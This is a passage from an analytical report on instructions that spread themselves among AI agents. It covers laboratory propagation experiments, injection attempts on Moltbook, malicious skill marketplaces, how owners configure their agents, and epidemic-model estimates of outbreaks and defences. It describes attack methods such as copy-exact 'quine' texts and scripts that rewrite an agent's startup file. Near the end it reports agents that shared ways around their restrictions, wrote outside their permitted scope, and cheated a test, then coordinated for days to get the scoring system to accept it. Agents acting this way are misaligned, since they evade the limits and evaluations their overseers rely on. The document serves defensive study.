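"Ordinary files" in this experiment included the memory file, because the software did not load it automatically. Hermes Agent does load its memory notes at the start of each session, so an instruction saved there might spread more like one in a startup file. If Ana's agent stored the footer request in a project file instead, it might never read the request in a later session.

This result is consistent with Zha and Wang's ranking of scheduled task files above startup files. The software loads both kinds automatically, while the 17 per cent figure is for files that may not enter the context at all. An owner could reasonably treat anything the software loads automatically as the greater risk.

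### How the message changes on the way

Ideas spread by persuasion are less stable than copied files because each agent may put the idea in its own words. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed beliefs through up to ten hops and measured drift by asking infected agents questions that would reveal the original belief. In many chains the infection rate held steady while the original belief faded, so agents were still passing on an idea, but no longer the one the researchers had planted.

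In one chain, a text about American dominance told agents that they depended on American technology, but later agents told each other that they depended on their machine's processor and operating system. In another chain, a text about the rights of AI systems shrank to a custom of treating the next agent with respect and recording that it had existed.

The researchers identify two causes. First, agents were often reluctant to overwrite OpenClaw's default text, so they merged the new idea with its general advice about being helpful and resourceful. Second, each agent condensed the message when retelling it and tended to make it more acceptable. Harmful beliefs are especially prone to this second change, because the next agent is most likely to soften or drop the harmful part.

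Texts that survived with their content intact usually asked the recipient to copy some or all of the text exactly. The researchers compare them to a quine, a program whose output is its own source code. Exact copying keeps small changes from adding up as each agent passes on the version it received. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its startup file with such a text. Haiku was more reluctant, and the beliefs that lasted among Haiku agents spread in separate files that the agents shared word for word.

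Zhang and colleagues found the same problem on AgentWorm's direct route. Zha and Wang report that texts designed to survive summarising kept more of their intent to persist and spread, although their exact wording was still vulnerable to heavy compression. They publish no figures. If they are right, a text can resist drift either by keeping its exact wording or by having a meaning that survives rewording.

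Newer models also copy instructions imperfectly. Infected assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* repeated the instruction in 68 per cent of the documents they wrote, and word for word in 55 per cent. They left it out of 32 per cent and reworded it in about 13 per cent, which contradicts the paper's inference that assistants reword the instruction far more often than they drop it. Rewording was more common with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which repeated the instruction in 83 per cent of documents but word for word in only 64 per cent.

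Changes to an instruction as it is passed on can occasionally help it spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action texts for 20 hops, deleting every file except the startup file between sessions. All four texts reached the last hop. Altered versions of two of them died out quickly, but the cryptocurrency and installation texts accumulated changes, and some of the surviving versions infected new agents more often than the originals did. A few versions included an invitation for the next agent to change the text.

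This is natural selection on a very small scale, since only versions that infect another agent reach the next hop. The evidence is preliminary. The researchers tested each version in 50 meetings, which leaves an uncertainty of up to about 14 percentage points either way, and the best of several versions will tend to look better than it is. They also wiped the other files, which real agents would not do, so the text could survive in only one place.

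The evolved texts shared a style, with frequent references to consciousness, persistence and science-fiction networks. Most of the other models the researchers tested produced the same themes when asked to write such a text, so the style seems to come largely from how language models imagine a spreading idea. Removing the style generally weakened the harmful beliefs but made little consistent difference to the action texts. When the researchers strengthened an internal pattern of activity associated with the style in two open models, the models contacted other agents more often. That pattern may also have encoded plain encouragement to spread, so the experiment doesn't prove that the style caused the increase.

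### Busy agents and a simulated social network

The chain favoured the attacker because most of its agents started with nothing to do and another agent waiting to talk to them. When the researchers varied these conditions, agents whose startup file contained no real identity were more susceptible than those with OpenClaw's default text. However, a definite personality did not protect them, and an agent with a pirate persona adopted the installation text in character.

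Giving the agents programming tasks reduced the spread, mainly by distracting them. An infected agent would start a session, find its unfinished project and fail to mention the planted text. This protection may fail if an agent finishes its work early and returns to the instruction. Telling agents that they were meeting through a social network also lowered infection rates, because they trusted messages from strangers less. A short warning about self-spreading ideas almost completely stopped the action texts from spreading.

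To test a more realistic network, the researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Six agents first filled it with posts and comments. Then a clean agent visited, and the top post in its feed contained the planted text. If the agent saved the text, the software wiped the agent's context, moved the site's clock forward two hours and let the agent post again. The next clean agent saw that post instead of the original.

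Extensive searches found no text that infected a second agent in this way, even when the agents had empty startup files and the requested action was harmless. Posts could infect the first visitor, but this was difficult because agents were suspicious of them and had plenty of other things to read. The spread then stopped because the infected agent's own post mixed the instruction with philosophical discussions from elsewhere on the site, and this diluted version persuaded no other agents. In private conversation, agents had copied the successful text whole, but when writing for an audience they wrote their own versions.

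The researchers got further only when an ordinary program did part of the copying. The planted text led an agent to run a script that replaced the agent's startup file with an infected one. This version spread over one hop about 60 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.4, and did not work on Haiku. The researchers did not test further hops. The result supports the idea that dilution was the obstacle, because with the script an agent no longer had to save the text faithfully.

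The imitation site had only a few participants, and returning agents often recognised their names, which may have made a new post seem pointless. But its feed was also far smaller than a real network's and showed the planted post at the top, which probably made spread easier. The researchers think spread would be harder on Moltbook, and they found no successful outbreak when they searched its archive.

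### Influence that no agent can see, and newer models

All these texts made open requests, which the recipient could refuse. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested a hidden form of influence. They gave one agent a prompt containing text with no apparent connection to the concept they wanted it to favour. The resulting bias spread through a network of six agents, weakening along the way but not disappearing. Because such a bias is not an instruction and can spread without any agent agreeing to pass it on, Sonnet 4.6's habit of rejecting requests to self-replicate would not apply.

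*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports related tests on 11 more recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each test starts with an agent that already has a harmful goal but cannot pursue it in its current environment, and checks whether the agent saves that goal in memory for a later session to take up. In most conditions, the same model runs both sessions. The tests therefore show whether a harmful goal persists across sessions, but not whether an outsider can persuade a well-behaved agent to adopt one.

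That paper leaves Claude Fable 5 out of its combined rates because the provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios. The filters are separate from the model, so these blocks don't show whether Fable 5 would have resisted by itself. *Share-Borne AI Virus* is still the best evidence of spread between agents on newer models, though its assistants exchanged files and never spoke to each other.

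### When an attacker would need persuasion

Papadopoulos and colleagues regard mind viruses as a real but currently limited threat, partly because an attacker usually has easier options. In a coding team like theirs, the agents share one machine, so controlling a single agent already gives access to it. On a public social network, an attacker can flood the site with automated posts instead of hoping that agents will repeat one. A text that spreads also takes considerable effort to develop and may fail when the model or setting changes.

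Persuasion is more useful when the attacker cannot reach the target directly. A company might have one agent that answers outside e-mail and another, several steps away, that can make payments. The low adoption on the restricted coding network suggests that getting past even one intermediary is hard, but the action texts in the chain got past many, at least when every agent ran on the same susceptible model. An established infection would also be hard to remove. Unless the company reset most of the infected agents at once or made them immune, the rest could reinfect the clean ones.

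## What has been observed among deployed agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues' imitation of Moltbook had only a handful of regular users. The real site opened on 28 January 2026 and listed about 1.5 million registered agents three days later. Its posts are public, so researchers can search them for instructions spreading among agents that ordinary people set up and left running. They have found many attempts to spread instructions and some agents that complied, but no confirmed case of an instruction that agents kept passing to each other.

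### Counting injection attempts

For their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Simula research laboratory in Oslo collected 19,802 posts from Moltbook's first days, a little under half of all those on the site at the time. They found that 506 of the posts, about 2.6 per cent, contained hidden instructions for AI agents that might read them.

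The report does not explain how Riegler and Gautam identified the 506 posts, or whether anyone checked them by hand. A single account wrote 60 of them, nearly all duplicates asking readers to upvote the post and follow certain accounts. The report also attributes 61 per cent of one kind of injection to another account, but that percentage refers to a separate set of 28 comments.

*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a self-published analysis of 137,014 items from Moltbook, reported a rate of 10.07 per cent, about four times Simula's figure. The samples differ, and the definitions may too, so neither figure is a reliable rate for the whole site.

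Both figures count attempts, not infections. A planted post only creates an opportunity for exposure, the first of the four steps in Zha and Wang's cycle. Even if every agent obeyed a request for an upvote, the only result would be upvotes. Riegler and Gautam call manipulation between AI systems "both effective and scalable" in their abstract, but they counted the posts and did not measure what the posts led other agents to do.

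The agents were not necessarily acting on their own initiative. Riegler explains in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the most manipulative accounts had instructions to behave that way.

Zenity Labs, a security research group, obtained better evidence of how live agents respond by publishing posts on Moltbook that linked to a website it controlled. The Decoder reports that more than 1,000 distinct "agent endpoints" from over 70 countries visited the website within a week. Each visit meant that an agent had read a post during a scheduled run and followed the link without its owner asking it to. Zenity deliberately limited the test to recording harmless visits.

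The test shows that strangers could reach many working agents and get them to act. It doesn't show that any of them would have saved or repeated an instruction, and following a link is fairly normal for an agent on a social network. Crude injections did not work in Zenity's laboratory tests, which is another reason not to read Simula's 506 attempts as a count of successes.

### Searching the archive for spread

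Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for actual transmission in an archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. They first removed every post that mentioned a cryptocurrency token central to a long spam campaign, which left about 700,000. They then used keywords to find about 35,000 posts containing, for example, requests that readers repost something or change their own instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, from about 400 accounts, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus.

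That is about 0.3 per cent of the posts they searched, roughly a ninth of Simula's rate. A lower rate is expected because they looked for text meant to spread itself, whereas Simula counted any instruction aimed at an agent.

Next, they looked for later posts that might descend from each attempt, searching for the same links or unusual names, matching runs of ten words, and similar overall meaning. All three methods found essentially the same clusters. In each cluster, which at first looked like an outbreak, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. When those accounts stopped posting, new posts soon stopped too, whereas they would have continued if other agents had been passing the message on.

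The most prominent example was an invitation to post in one section of the site, with instructions to remember the request and attach the whole invitation to future posts, much like the footer in Ana's project notes. Some agents did post there, but the great majority of the posts came from seven accounts that posted at matching, regular intervals and were probably controlled by one person. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the invitation travelled at most one hop.

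One partial exception was a religion for agents called Crustafarianism. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others continued for a while after that agent slowed down. The religion's website offered an installation command that replaced an agent's startup file and memory with text about the religion, so an ordinary program did part of the copying. Agents other than the main poster wrote fewer than ten of the posts that included the command. Crustafarianism was also popular with people online, and some owners may have introduced their agents to it.

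The researchers describe this as a light study, and it could have missed cases. A keyword search finds open requests to repost but may miss unusually worded ones. The matching methods would fail to match a message that changed a great deal as it spread, as many beliefs did in the researchers' own chain experiments. The half of the archive they set aside as spam could also contain copying between agents.

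Still, the texts that lasted longest in those experiments usually spread word for word, and this search was well suited to finding such copies, so it would probably have found a large outbreak of them. If each of the 400 accounts made one independent attempt and the search would have caught any success, finding none puts the success rate below about 0.75 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Both assumptions make this limit too low, since one person can run several accounts and the search was imperfect.

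Even a rate that low would apply only to the attackers on Moltbook. The laboratory teams improved their texts over many trial runs, and there is no sign that these accounts did the same. The archive is therefore better evidence about casual attempts than about what a determined attacker could do.

### What public posts leave out

An agent could read a post and save its instruction without ever mentioning it on Moltbook, and the archive would not show that the agent had kept it. The agent could also pass the instruction on by e-mail, in a private chat or in a shared document, which these researchers did not examine.

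A public repost can make an agent look infected when it is not. The agent may pass on an instruction once by copying a message that is in its context, but save nothing, so its next session starts without the instruction.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent wrote the repost. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes attacks on Moltbook that seem aimed at agents, but does not establish whether people or agents devised them. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite other work that concludes that people with automated accounts produced much of the site's seemingly spontaneous behaviour.

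To settle these questions, researchers would need copies of agents' memory notes, skills and startup files from before and after the agents read a suspect post. Those files are on the owners' machines, so the owners would have to agree to share them.

### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Skills are easier to study because a marketplace publishes them before any agent installs them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills that appeared on ClawHub within a few days. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected people's computers. One reached ClawHub's front page and tricked users into pasting a command that downloaded harmful scripts.

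Automated scanners produce much larger counts, but these depend heavily on which scanner the researchers trust. *Context Matters* (2026) compares five scanners on 27,111 skills from the Skills.sh marketplace. At least one scanner flagged 19.29 per cent of the skills as malicious, about 160 times the 0.12 per cent (33 skills) that all five flagged.

ClawHub's scanners disagree just as widely. *After the Party* (2026) covers 65,175 listings there. Three scanners returned usable results for 61,990 of them and disagreed on 23,702 of those, or 38 per cent. Most warnings were also mild. The scanner based on a language model labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. Combining the first scanner's two labels would make about a third of ClawHub appear dangerous, though nearly all of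 those listings were labelled only suspicious.

In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a Cisco scanner was tested on skills already known to be malicious or harmless. It caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. At those rates, if 1 per cent of the skills in a marketplace of 10,000 were malicious, the scanner would catch about 91 of the 100 malicious skills and raise 5,445 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

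False alarms often arise because useful skills do some of the same things as harmful ones. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports 34 critical findings from a scan of a library of 163 skills. Of these, 28 came from three rules that flag any skill that both reads a stored setting and connects to the internet. Password stealers do both, as does any skill that looks up its own access key to log in to the service it was written for. The library's maintainers treat this pattern as a systematic false alarm, though they found and fixed a real problem when reviewing an earlier scan.

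Researchers get firmer evidence when they run a suspect skill and watch what it does. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study in which Liu and colleagues examined nearly 100,000 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that some were malicious.

A confirmed malicious skill is not necessarily self-propagating. A thief who uploads a fake trading tool can rely on the marketplace to deliver it to each victim. These scans did not measure whether a skill leads an agent to rewrite its startup file and recommend the skill to other agents, which is how AgentWorm's skill route worked. They do show that strangers can put harmful skills where agents' owners look for useful ones, which AgentWorm depended on.

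### How owners set up their agents

Whether a planted instruction can reach a startup file also depends on how the owner has configured the agent. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected all the OpenClaw configuration files publicly indexed on GitHub. They found 104 files in 88 projects: 49 templates, 36 backups of configurations somebody had used, 14 active deployments and 5 files in the wrong format. After they removed duplicates and unreadable files, 82 remained. None turned on OpenClaw's sandbox, which keeps an agent's file changes away from the real startup file.

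| Configuration files | Number | Restrict commands | Use the sandbox | Control who can connect to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All readable files, including templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

Most of the people who made the backups had thought about security, since 29 of the 36 files controlled who could connect to the agent. These controls keep strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but they don't protect it from planted instructions in the web pages or group messages it opens.

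Inconvenience may explain why so few people restricted commands. Zhang and colleagues found 14 public reports of problems with OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One owner, who wrote that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day, chose a looser setting.

Zhang and colleagues also scanned 393 identity templates from two large community collections. These templates are ready-made startup files that give an agent a personality and some rules. Of the 393, 177 (45 per cent) included some security advice, such as a rule against recording access keys. The researchers report that no template told the agent to protect its own configuration files from other agents' instructions, but elsewhere in the paper they write that fewer than five did, which is about 1 per cent at most.

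Files on GitHub are an imperfect guide to how people run their agents. Templates are examples for others to adapt, so only the 50 backups and active deployments are direct evidence of real use. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances that month, so these 50 files represent about 0.1 per cent of them. If they were a random sample, finding no sandbox among the 50 would still be consistent with up to about 7 per cent of owners using one.

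Public configuration files are not a random sample. A company with a security team would probably keep its configuration private and would also be more likely to use a sandbox. A configuration file may also omit protection that exists outside OpenClaw. For example, an owner might run the whole agent on a spare computer. This would protect the owner's other files, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an instruction from spreading, because the agent could still rewrite its own startup file.

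The survey is reasonable evidence that most owners did not use the sandbox in April 2026, especially since they had to turn it on themselves, but it doesn't show that nobody did. Usage data from OpenClaw's developers would give a better and more recent answer.

### When agents share their own notes

In 2026, agents also passed procedures to each other on the open internet without an outsider planting anything, as far as the published evidence shows. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues describe finding about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on a little-used German wiki. Nearly all the activity took place between 24 May and 22 June. The agents were working on timed research questions and were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

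The agents used the wiki to share answers, links and ways around their restrictions. One agent reported that it had successfully used another agent's method 14 minutes after the method appeared. When an agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages, it made a backup page. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. Reuters quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company had disclosed relevant incidents and acted in good faith.

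In this incident, procedures written by one agent reached others through a shared document, outside a laboratory network. But the agents seem to have reused the notes because they helped with the task, not because of any instruction to copy them. Von Arx and colleagues could not see the agents' internal reasoning, so they could only infer the agents' motives. They also did not trace any single note through a series of agents that each saved it and passed it on.

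A similar exchange preceded an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. According to Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. Within four hours, agents developed a way to cheat throughout the test they were taking, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. Von Arx and colleagues believe these were different agents from those on the wiki.

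Both incidents involved agents that OpenAI was running internally, not assistants belonging to the public. They are still relevant to planted instructions, because agents that readily use each other's notes might also use a note from an outsider. The wiki accepted public edits, so an attacker who discovered what the agents were doing could have added such a note.

### Other worms that involve AI

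News reports also use the term "AI worm" for malicious programs that use a language model to make the attack decisions a human hacker would otherwise make. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a research prototype. According to *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026), the prototype can spread between devices without human guidance, though not all experts see cause for panic. These worms spread as programs and can infect computers that have no agent on them, so cleaning up agents' memory notes would not stop them.

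A worm in a software package is also different, because it copies its own code into other packages, which programmers then install. Such a worm might steal an AI coding tool's access keys or change its settings, but the tool would not make the copies.

These cases are best sorted by what makes the next copy. An instruction is self-propagating, in the sense used for the experiments, if an agent reads it and reproduces it. If ordinary code does all the copying, the case belongs with conventional malware, even if the code uses a model or attacks one. Some cases are mixed, such as Crustafarianism, where agents could recommend a command and a program then rewrote the startup file.

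| Case | What spread | What made the copies | Furthest confirmed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation on Moltbook | A request to post and repeat the invitation | Mostly seven coordinated accounts, with some help from other agents | One hop at most |
| Crustafarianism | A religion and an installation command | Agents, possibly people, and an ordinary program | No clear chain between agents |
| Fake skills on ClawHub | Malicious software | Downloads from the marketplace | Individual victims |
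| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Answers and methods the agents had written | Agents that posted and reused notes | At least one agent reported using another's method |
| Research prototype that uses a model | A malicious program | The program itself | Devices in an experiment |

None of these cases is a confirmed example of an outsider's instruction passing through several agents with different owners. Such an outbreak could easily go unnoticed if the agents were carriers like those in the AgentWorm experiments, because their owners would discover the infection only by reading the agents' files or noticing something odd in their messages.

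## What epidemic models predict from the measured rates

Laboratory teams have measured how often one agent infects another, but nobody has confirmed an outbreak among deployed agents. Epidemic models predict whether an infection will spread, and how far, from the chance that a contact passes it on, the number of contacts, and the time an infection lasts. For agents, researchers have measured only the chance per contact, and have had to guess how many contacts agents have and how soon their owners clean them up.

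### The threshold

Researchers at IBM adapted these models to computer viruses in 1991. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, describe the simplest version. Each machine is either infected or not. An infected machine has some chance each day of infecting another one (the virus's birth rate) and some chance that its owner will find and remove the virus (the death rate). A cleaned machine can catch the virus again, so epidemiologists call this the susceptible-infected-susceptible model, or SIS. If i is the infected share of all machines, b the birth rate and d the death rate, then

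change in i per day = b × i × (1 − i) − d × i

The factor 1 − i accounts for contacts with machines that already have the virus, which cause no new infections. At the start of an outbreak this factor is close to 1, so the infection grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if b is smaller. An infection lasts 1/d days on average and causes about b new ones a day, so the reproduction number is b/d. The epidemic threshold is b/d = 1.

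Above the threshold, the share of machines infected levels off at 1 − d/b, where cleanups balance new infections. If the birth rate is five times the death rate, about 80 per cent of machines will be infected at any given time, though not always the same ones. The virus may also die out by chance before it spreads widely. In this simple version, the probability of that is d/b for an outbreak that starts with one machine, or one in five here.

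### Why most computer viruses stayed rare

IBM could compare the model with six years of data on virus incidents among several hundred thousand office PCs. Fewer than a tenth of the thousands of known viruses for the DOS operating system had ever caused an incident there. Well-prepared organisations had about one incident per quarter for every 1,000 PCs. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, attribute this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. Those above it spread slowly because people mostly exchanged disks and programs with the same few colleagues, whose machines were soon infected. White and colleagues found that growth under these conditions can be roughly linear.

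Forecasts that ignored all this did badly, and White and colleagues remark that people who predict disaster in this field have poor track records. In early 1992, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands of hard disks on 6 March. Later reports raised that to millions, but hardly anyone could find a verified case.

The simple model has trouble with these low numbers too. For a virus to level off at 1 per cent of machines, its birth rate would have to exceed its death rate by only about 1 per cent, and it is unlikely that many different viruses were all so finely balanced. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), looked for the explanation in the network. In their model most machines have a few connections and a few hubs have a great many. Hubs catch an infection early and pass it on widely, so even a feeble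 virus can survive. The infected share is approximately

2e^(−1/(mλ))

where λ is the infection rate along each connection divided by the cleanup rate, and the average machine has 2m connections. With an average of six connections, the share is about 7 per cent when λ is 0.1 and only a quarter of 1 per cent when λ is 0.05. In an evenly connected network with the same average, the infection would die out at either rate, because the threshold there is about 0.17.

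The model has no threshold, but infection levels in it are very low over a wide range of rates, as in the real data. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 viruses and found that strains typically lasted 6 to 14 months. Software to remove them usually appeared within days or weeks, but the strains persisted because some people had not installed it.

The claim that there is no threshold is strictly true only for an infinitely large network. A finite network has a positive threshold, as *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* explains. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also recover the usual threshold when very highly connected machines are rare enough. But an average can still hide a few hubs that keep an infection going. Among agents, a hub could be a popular skill, a member of many group chats or a briefing that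 everyone's assistant opens, like the document that directly infected 14 assistants in one of the file-sharing experiments. Protecting these hubs would probably do more than protecting the same number of randomly chosen agents.

### How quickly defenders must react

Code Red, which attacked web servers in July 2001, spread without any human action, unlike the viruses IBM tracked, which needed people to exchange disks or programs. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted its spread with the SIS equation minus the cleanup term. Early on, each infected server infected about 1.8 more per hour, so the number of infected servers doubled roughly every 23 minutes.

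The worm switched itself off that night and started again on 1 August, this time at a rate of about 0.7 per hour. Its program had not changed, so there must have been fewer servers left to infect. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had repaired more than half of them in the intervening 11 days. Code Red still doubled about once an hour. Repairing half the population helps a great deal when the reproduction number is 1.5, but an infection that doubles every hour while owners take days to respond has a reproduction number far above that.

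*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated two ways of containing the Code Red worm. A blacklist blocks traffic from each infected machine once it is identified. A content filter recognises the worm and blocks every copy, whichever machine sends it. Even if every machine on the internet took part, a blacklist had to react within 20 minutes of each infection to hold the worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. A filter could take two hours, because one captured copy was enough to block all the others.

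Even the filter worked less well when only some networks used it. In the model, when the customers of three-quarters of all networks used it, Code Red still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 best-connected networks, which carry other networks' traffic, kept infections below 5 per cent. But against a worm that probed ten times as fast, even the top 100 networks could not keep infections below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted. Those networks covered about 99 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines, but the worm could still spread over the remaining routes.

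In these simulations, the average outbreak had reached 55 per cent of vulnerable machines after four hours without any defence, but one in 20 had passed about 80 per cent. Moore and colleagues judged defences by the severe outbreaks, reasoning that a system built for the average one would regularly fail.

Isolating infected agents one at a time corresponds to the blacklist, and scanning messages for a known instruction corresponds to the content filter. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm looked different, a filter would do no better than a blacklist. The filter would therefore lose some of its extra time on AgentWorm's direct route, where the text changes as it is copied, but not on the skill and web routes.

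### AgentWorm's projection

Zhang and colleagues put their measured success rates into an SIS model of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Each infected agent contacts k others per cycle and infects each clean one with probability s. At the same time, owners clean a share g of the infected agents. The lasting infected share is then

1 − [−ln(1 − g)] / ln(1 + ks)

The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates. If each infected agent causes ks new infections in a cycle, the number of infected agents is multiplied by 1 + ks, which is a growth rate of ln(1 + ks). Cleanup multiplies that number by 1 − g, which is a rate of decline of −ln(1 − g). The fraction in the formula therefore corresponds to d/b in the IBM model.

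| Contacts per cycle (k) | Success rate (s) | Cleaned per cycle (g) | Lasting infected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% (MiniMax-M2.5) | 5% | 97% |
| 5 | 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 58% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 63% (average of five models) | 5% | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | None, the infection dies out |

With 5 per cent cleanup, the choice of model barely changes the projected infected share. Kimi was less than half as easy to infect as MiniMax, yet its projected share is 95 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for MiniMax. The difference is small because both models are far above the formula's threshold for persistence, ks = g/(1 − g). With five contacts per cycle, the infection would persist at any success rate above about 1 per cent. The projected shares therefore depend little on the results of the 2,250 trials and almost entirely on the contact and cleanup rates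 the researchers assumed.

Zhang and colleagues call five contacts a conservative choice but give no data on how many agents a typical OpenClaw agent interacts with. A contact in this model is also more than a single message, because the measured success rates include repeated attempts.

The paper concludes that frequent cleanup cannot prevent a large outbreak by itself. Its own formula doesn't support this, because it predicts extinction if owners clean more than a share ks/(1 + ks) of infected agents per cycle, which is 81 per cent for MiniMax and 67 per cent for Kimi. Whether owners could achieve this depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection doesn't give in hours or days. If a cycle is the half-hour between an agent's scheduled turns, cleaning even 5 per cent per cycle would be fast, removing half of all infections within seven hours. At the same rate per cycle, removing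 half would take three months if a cycle is a week.

The paper gives two figures for how long an outbreak would take with MiniMax, about five cycles in one place and seven or eight in another. The longer figure is right, because an outbreak that starts from one agent and multiplies by 5.2 per cycle has infected fewer than 4,000 agents after five cycles. The outbreak's speed in real time is also uncertain, since the paper doesn't define the length of a cycle and eight cycles could take four hours or two months.

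The table's last row predicts extinction at 50 per cent cleanup because the formula in effect lets owners clean agents in the same cycle in which they caught the infection. The number of infected agents is then multiplied by about 0.8 each cycle (1.63 × 0.5). If new infections always survive until the next cycle, the outbreak grows instead. An agent stays infected for two cycles on average and infects 0.63 others in each, causing 1.26 new infections, which is above the threshold of 1. The same change would raise the cleanup rate needed to stop the spread among Kimi agents from 37 per cent to nearly 60.

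The choice of s is also a problem, because Zhang and colleagues used the success rate for the full cycle, which leaves out agents that spread the text without running the payload. When they blocked the commands that the payloads needed, full-cycle success dropped to zero, but 70 per cent of trials still passed the text on. The formula would predict no outbreak with s at zero and 3.5 new infections per agent per cycle with s at 0.7. A projection of spread should use the share of contacts that leave the new agent both storing the text and disposed to pass it on, whether or not the payload runs.

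### What it would take to stop the spread

In the rule from the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, each infected agent must meet more than 1/p others for the text to keep spreading, where p is the success rate per contact. This rule does not require cycles. At the 55 per cent success rate for text in a startup file, an agent must meet more than about 1.8 others before it stops spreading the text. At the 17 per cent rate for text in ordinary files, it must meet more than about 5.9. The mix of the two in those chains averages about 50 per cent, which puts the threshold at about two contacts.

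Suppose an infected agent meets one new agent a day, and its owner finds the problem after four days on average. If the text is in the infected agent's startup file, the agent causes an average of 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 new infections in that time. The table compares ways of reducing that number.

| Change | Contacts while infected | Success per contact | Agents that can catch it | New infections per agent |
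|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 55% | All | 2.2 |
| Half as many contacts | 2 | 55% | All | 1.1 |
| Half of agents immune | 4 | 55% | Half | 1.1 |
| Text confined to ordinary files | 4 | 17% | All | 0.7 |
| Cleanup after one day | 1 | 55% | All | 0.55 |
| Half the contacts and half immune | 2 | 55% | Half | 0.55 |

The factors multiply, so halving the contacts has the same effect on the reproduction number as immunising half the agents or cleaning up twice as fast. One halving is not enough here, but two are. Defenders who have no perfect measure can therefore combine several imperfect ones, provided that these fail independently. A second scanner that misses the same wording as the first adds no protection against it.

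Confining the text to ordinary files looks like the best single change apart from rapid cleanup, and an owner could do this by preventing the agent from editing startup files. However, the 17 per cent figure comes from agents that chose the side file themselves, and agents that would have used the startup file but could not might spread the text more often.

An outbreak below the epidemic threshold still infects some agents. When each infection causes 0.68 others on average, a single planted instruction infects about three agents in total, counting the first (1/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 3.1). At 0.9, it infects ten. An attacker can therefore infect many agents without an epidemic by planting the text in many places, much as criminals mailed out macro malware in bulk.

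The calculation is much less favourable at machine speed. An agent that met a new agent every half-hour would have 192 contacts in the same four days, and the instruction would spread if just over 0.5 per cent of them succeeded. Moore and colleagues argued that worms spread many orders of magnitude faster than viruses that rely on people, but are cleaned up at about the same rate, so most of the reassuring conclusions about thresholds no longer apply. Limiting how many unfamiliar agents an agent may contact in a day would help narrow the gap between the speed of spread and the speed of cleanup.

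To stop the spread, the share of agents that are immune must be at least 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number without immunity. For the example above, that is 55 per cent. In the file-sharing experiments with 30 people each, each infected assistant initially infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, so immunity in 23 to 52 per cent of assistants would have been enough if those rates had held. AgentWorm's projection gives much higher thresholds. With five contacts and 5 per cent of infected agents cleaned per cycle, 99 per cent of MiniMax agents would need immunity, falling to 76 per cent if owners cleaned half the infected agents per cycle. The experiments counted infections directly, while the projection assumed the number of contacts, which is a reason to give more weight to the lower range. However, the experimenters also arranged how files circulated.

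Immune agents may clean up infected agents as well as block the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran meetings between infected agents and agents forewarned about self-spreading ideas, and in many of these meetings the forewarned agent persuaded the infected one to rewrite its startup file. A model in which immune agents only block the text would leave out this cleanup.

### Testing the assumptions

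Most of these calculations assume that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. But an office assistant may deal with the same five colleagues' assistants every week, so after the first week it meets no new ones. The infection then spreads beyond the group only if a member has contacts elsewhere. The assumption therefore tends to overstate how fast an infection spreads, as it did for viruses on floppy disks, though it can understate the risk from agents with unusually many contacts.

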